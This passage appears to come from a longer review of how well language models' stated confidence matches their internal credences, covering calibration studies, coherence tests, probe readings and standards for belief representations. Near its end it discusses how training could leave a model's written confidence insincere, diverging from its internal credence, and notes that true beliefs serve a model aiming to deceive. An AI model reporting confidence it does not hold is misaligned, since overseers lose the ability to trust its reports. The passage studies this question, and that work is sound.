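Hekler and colleagues observed the reverse case with photographs blurred or otherwise corrupted at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, the older networks became more overconfident. The newer ones were underconfident on clean photographs, so they at first became better calibrated as their accuracy fell towards their confidence. Temperature scaling corrected the underconfidence on clean photographs, but this removed the margin that had helped on damaged ones. At the two most severe levels, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. The newer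 networks' better calibration on damaged images therefore came partly from their underconfidence offsetting the overconfidence that damage causes.

Language models show similar problems. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a temperature fitted on one dataset works poorly on others, so a developer would need a separate temperature for each dataset. Confidence learned by fine-tuning, as in ConfTuner, can have the same weakness. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* proposes adjusting the model and the temperature together during training, in the hope of finding an equally capable model for which one temperature suits many tasks.

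*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) also changes the training. It fine-tunes Llama3-8B on easy science questions, tests it on harder science questions and on commonsense questions, and reports that its method keeps the model's confidence well calibrated on them. On corrupted images, the method had a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of corruption. These tests cover only a few chosen changes of domain. A developer who moves a model to a new kind of question needs some answers from that domain that are known to be right or wrong, to check whether the answers the model gives with 80% confidence are still right about 80% of the time.

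## Whether a language model has credences for its reports to match

Immodesty compares a forecaster's report with her own credence, so it requires a credence that exists apart from the report. A person who says 80% may privately think 60%. A language model produces several numbers that could count as its private credence, and they often differ.

### Four candidates

Suppose we want to know a model's credence that Canberra is the capital of Australia. We could use any of these:

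- *Token probability*: the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether Canberra is the capital.
- *Sampled frequency*: the share of, say, 100 separate answers that name Canberra.
- *Written confidence*: the percentage the model writes when asked how sure it is.
- *Probe reading*: the output of a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict whether a statement is true from the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes the statement).

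Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, object that token probabilities attach to words, whereas credences attach to propositions. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same proposition, so we can add their probabilities, but there is no obvious way to combine 70% on "yes" with 12% on "probably". This problem is often small in practice. When Li, He and Li (2026) told Qwen3.8-27B to answer yes or no in *Beyond Calibration*, those two words typically received about 97% of the probability. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities, which is a more serious problem.

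How often a model gives an answer across repeated samples depends on the temperature and other settings the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest keeping the temperature used in training and sampling from all possible tokens, but they still see no established reason why the frequencies should reflect credences. The correctness reward adds a reason for doubt, because it pushes these frequencies towards 0 or 100%.

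They also object that the confidence a model writes is only one of several figures it could have written. Averaging many responses would help with that, but the written confidence is also the report we want to check. If it were the credence as well, every report would match the credence by definition, and no report could be insincere.

A probe reading avoids this circularity, but the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies truth. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could succeed even if the activations represented desires, as long as the model's desires were stronger for true propositions.

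### How far the candidates disagree

In a study of small Qwen2.5 models, Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree, not whether the answers would be right. They found a rank correlation of only 0.086 between the probe readings and the models' written confidence, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The probe readings agreed moderately well with sampled frequencies in most of the tests.

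Written confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. They used a scale from 0 to 100, a set of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The highest correlation between any two of these formats was 0.25. In the third format, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0, so answering was worthwhile if the chance of being right was above two-thirds. The models stated at least 90% confidence in 87% of their responses on the numerical scale, yet passed on 27% of those questions. Either they did not have the confidence they wrote, or it did not guide their choices.

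*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that written confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability, depending on the model, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Gemma-3-4B was right 16% of the time, and its expected calibration error was 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.78 for written confidence.

Calibration is the wrong test for deciding which number is the model's real credence, since a person's real credences can be badly calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) also notes that studies disagree about which number is better calibrated, and shows that the result can change with the method of comparison even when the answers are the same.

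### Tests of coherence

Researchers can test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another without knowing the right answers. Li and colleagues used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. In 100 of them, the task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked for the probability that it applied and, separately, the probability that it did not, which gave 480 pairs that should each add up to 1. They compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a model trained to return probabilities instead of text.

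| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, written confidence | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, token probability | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |

Qwen's two kinds of probability were off in opposite directions, so the incoherence depends partly on how we get the probability from the model. Jev's errors were smaller, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. RLCR's confidences in rival answers also sometimes added up to more than 1.

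Some stronger models pass the simplest tests. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. But GPT-5 made some errors with combined claims, such as rating "A and B" as more likely than one of its parts.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models a harder test. In one item, a textile plant may close, and a newspaper of unknown reliability has reported that it will not. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so its overall chance of closing is

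0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash did much worse on items that combined several claims and described the evidence only in words. Its average gap there was equivalent to about 15 points for a probability near 50%.

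He also asked some questions in three wordings. Gemini and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap over the whole test, but GLM's gap varied mostly with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's gap remained under every wording. In all seven models, less coherent answers tended to be less accurate, so a large gap can be a sign of an unreliable answer.

Irrelevant details can matter even more than wording. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the incoherence of forecasts about stock returns as the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against them. Adding irrelevant context could make this profit about ten times as large.

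Passing such tests does not show that a model has credences. On Potash's simplest items, which stated every number and did not combine several claims, all seven models were almost perfectly coherent, but this may show only that they can calculate. Li and colleagues note that a system could pass all their tests by always giving each label 1/3 and its negation 2/3. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) finds that larger models seem more coherent partly because their confidence is more degenerate. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even if every pair of answers is coherent, there may be no single set of probabilities that fits them all.

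Failing the tests is also ambiguous, because a model may answer in different roles and it is unclear whether those answers should agree. An actor who plays two characters with different opinions is not incoherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) therefore recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions.

### Why incoherent numbers cannot be immodest

The guarantee of strict propriety covers only coherent credences. Qwen's token probabilities averaged 11% for "the label is entailment" and 42% for "the label is not entailment". Suppose a model gave these two figures for a single item. To find which pair of reports has the lowest expected Brier loss, we would need a weight for each outcome, but the two figures imply conflicting weights.

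| Where the weights come from | Weight on entailment | Weight on no entailment | Best pair of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11% alone | 0.11 | 0.89 | 11% and 89% |
| The 42% alone | 0.58 | 0.42 | 58% and 42% |
| Both figures as they stand | 0.11 | 0.42 | 21% and 79% |

The model's own pair doesn't minimise expected loss under any of these choices. If we use both figures as they stand, its expected loss is 0.25, while the best pair's is 0.17. Other weights wouldn't change this, because the best pair always adds up to 100%, unlike the model's. As with any incoherent pair, some coherent pairs, such as 34.5% and 65.5%, would have a lower Brier loss whatever the truth is.

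A strictly proper reward can still favour calibrated confidence reports in a model without credences, because the guarantee it gives trainers depends only on the actual frequencies of outcomes. But we can't explain this effect by saying that the model expects to score best by reporting what it thinks.

Making the numbers coherent afterwards doesn't always help. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* adjusted one model's probabilities without further training. When the adjustment made claims and their negations consistent, accuracy rose from 53% to 61%. When it made paraphrases agree, accuracy fell from 50% to 47%. (Accuracy here counts right and wrong verdicts, so a better Brier score need not improve it.)

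### When an internal state counts as a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for beliefs inside the network. They argue that the usual way of eliciting credences, paying people according to their Brier score, does not work on a language model, because it cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Reinforcement learning does give models a Brier reward, but it changes their parameters, so it can alter or create the state that a payment is supposed to reveal.

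They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*. The state must mostly be right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. If it comes in degrees, it should do well under a strictly proper score.
- *Coherence*. It must roughly obey the laws of logic or probability, give the same result for sentences with the same meaning, and cover combinations such as "A and B".
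- *Uniformity*. The same method of reading it must work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- *Use*. The model must use it to decide what to write. If researchers alter the state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false, for example, the model should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

No single condition is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were over 80% accurate on simple statements. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to 40–60%. Coherence alone is also too weak, since a state that tracks what most Westerners believe could be coherent.

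One objection to the accuracy condition is that a thinker can have reasonable beliefs that are false. A model trained on a library of falsehoods might represent them just as another model represents truths. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness may be the better standard in philosophy, but prefer accuracy because it is easier to test and helps explain why models perform well.

Uniformity raises a similar worry. They mention weak evidence that models represent truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities, and admit that a model tracking truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense. These two conditions therefore partly measure how useful a state is to researchers. A state that fails them could still be a belief, though it would be hard to find.

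The use condition is the closest to what we ordinarily mean by belief, but it is hard to test. True beliefs help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform, so researchers can't predict how a belief should affect a model's output without knowing the model's aims. Keeling and Street add that a state that marks sentences as true or false need not come in degrees. Even a state that clearly counts as a belief might therefore not be a credence, the numerical degree of belief that immodesty requires.

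### A learned skill or an expressed uncertainty

Training that makes a model's written confidence calibrated has two possible interpretations. On the *skill view*, the model had no credences beforehand for its figures to report, and it has learned to write figures that match frequencies. On the *expression view*, the model already represented its uncertainty and has learned to put it into words.

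The skill view starts from the fact that the reward depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. A model can therefore improve its score by using any clue that predicts errors. It could learn to state 40% confidence on questions about obscure people because its answers to such questions are often wrong, without representing any doubt about a particular answer. For example, a LLaMA model trained with ConfTuner learned to rate GPT-4o's answers, although it had no access to any uncertainty inside GPT-4o.

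Ghosh and colleagues tested how early in the network a probe could predict whether the model's answers would be inconsistent. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe at that early stage did no better than a classifier that used only which words the question contained. A probe that seems to detect inner uncertainty may therefore be detecting what the question is about.

The expression view gains support from evidence that models contain information about their errors that they don't write down. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters usually state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does. In the ConfTuner experiments, training only a new output layer on an unchanged LLaMA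 recovered most of the available improvement.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) comes closest to providing evidence of introspection. It finds that a representation of confidence forms while the model is answering, before anyone asks for a rating, and that the model later retrieves it to write the rating. This representation accounts for much of the variation in written confidence that token probabilities do not explain. The result counts against a simple skill view on which the model works out a suitable rating only when asked. But it doesn't show that the representation existed before post-training, or that it is coherent across a claim and its negation. The representation may estimate only whether the answer just given is right.

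Other evidence suggests that a model's internal information is only loosely connected to the confidence figures it writes. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Miao and Ungar found in 2026 that a model's activations encode calibration and written confidence along unrelated directions. Supporters of the expression view can reply that the model has the information but hasn't yet learned to express it.

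Transfer to new tasks might help decide between the views. If training connects an existing uncertainty to the written figure, the connection should also work on unfamiliar questions, whereas a skill based on superficial clues should often fail there. CalibSFT, the fine-tuning on varied confidence figures, improved calibration on questions outside its training domain. Wang and colleagues checked this by measuring confidence in two other ways. When they averaged the possible confidence figures, weighted by their probabilities, the Brier score on those questions fell from 0.312 to 0.228. When they averaged the figures from responses that agreed on an answer, the ECE fell from 0.305 to 0.182.

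Both measures start from the confidence the model writes. They show that the improvement does not depend on which figure the model samples, but they do not connect it to a separate internal credence. Transfer was only partial in other experiments, such as ConfTuner's training on school mathematics. Some superficial clues, such as the rarity of a name, could also be useful on many kinds of question.

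The evidence supports the expression view's claim that models already have useful information about their errors, but it gives much less support to calling that information a credence. A better test would be to alter the internal representation and check whether the model's stated confidence, its choice between answering and passing, and its confidence in the negated claim all change to match.

### Sincere reports and calibrated reports

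A report is sincere if it matches the speaker's own credence, whether or not it is calibrated. The earlier forecaster who said 90% of events that happened 60% of the time was sincere but uncalibrated. If she had said 60% only because her employer wanted that figure, she would have been calibrated but insincere. (The case is less clear if she disowns her credence, like Blackwell and Drucker's forecaster who discovers that she updated wrongly.)

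A model's report can also be calibrated without being sincere. Keeling and Street quote Stephanie Lin and colleagues' warning that a model "could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual". If the model has no credence, its report is neither sincere nor insincere, though it may still be useful.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise separates faithfulness to a model's underlying confidence from usefulness, which includes calibration. It tests faithfulness by checking whether the reported confidence stays the same when the question is reworded. A change can reveal an unfaithful report, but passing the test doesn't establish faithfulness, since a model that wrote 95% after every answer would pass.

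Suppose researchers found that a model had an internal credence of 90% in each of a group of answers, of which 60% are right. An immodest forecaster with that credence would report 90% under a strictly proper rule, but training with the same rule pushes the model to write 60%, because that scores best on those answers. If the internal credence also moves to 60%, the new report is both sincere and calibrated. If only the written figure changes, training has made the reports calibrated by making them insincere. The model gets the same score in both cases.
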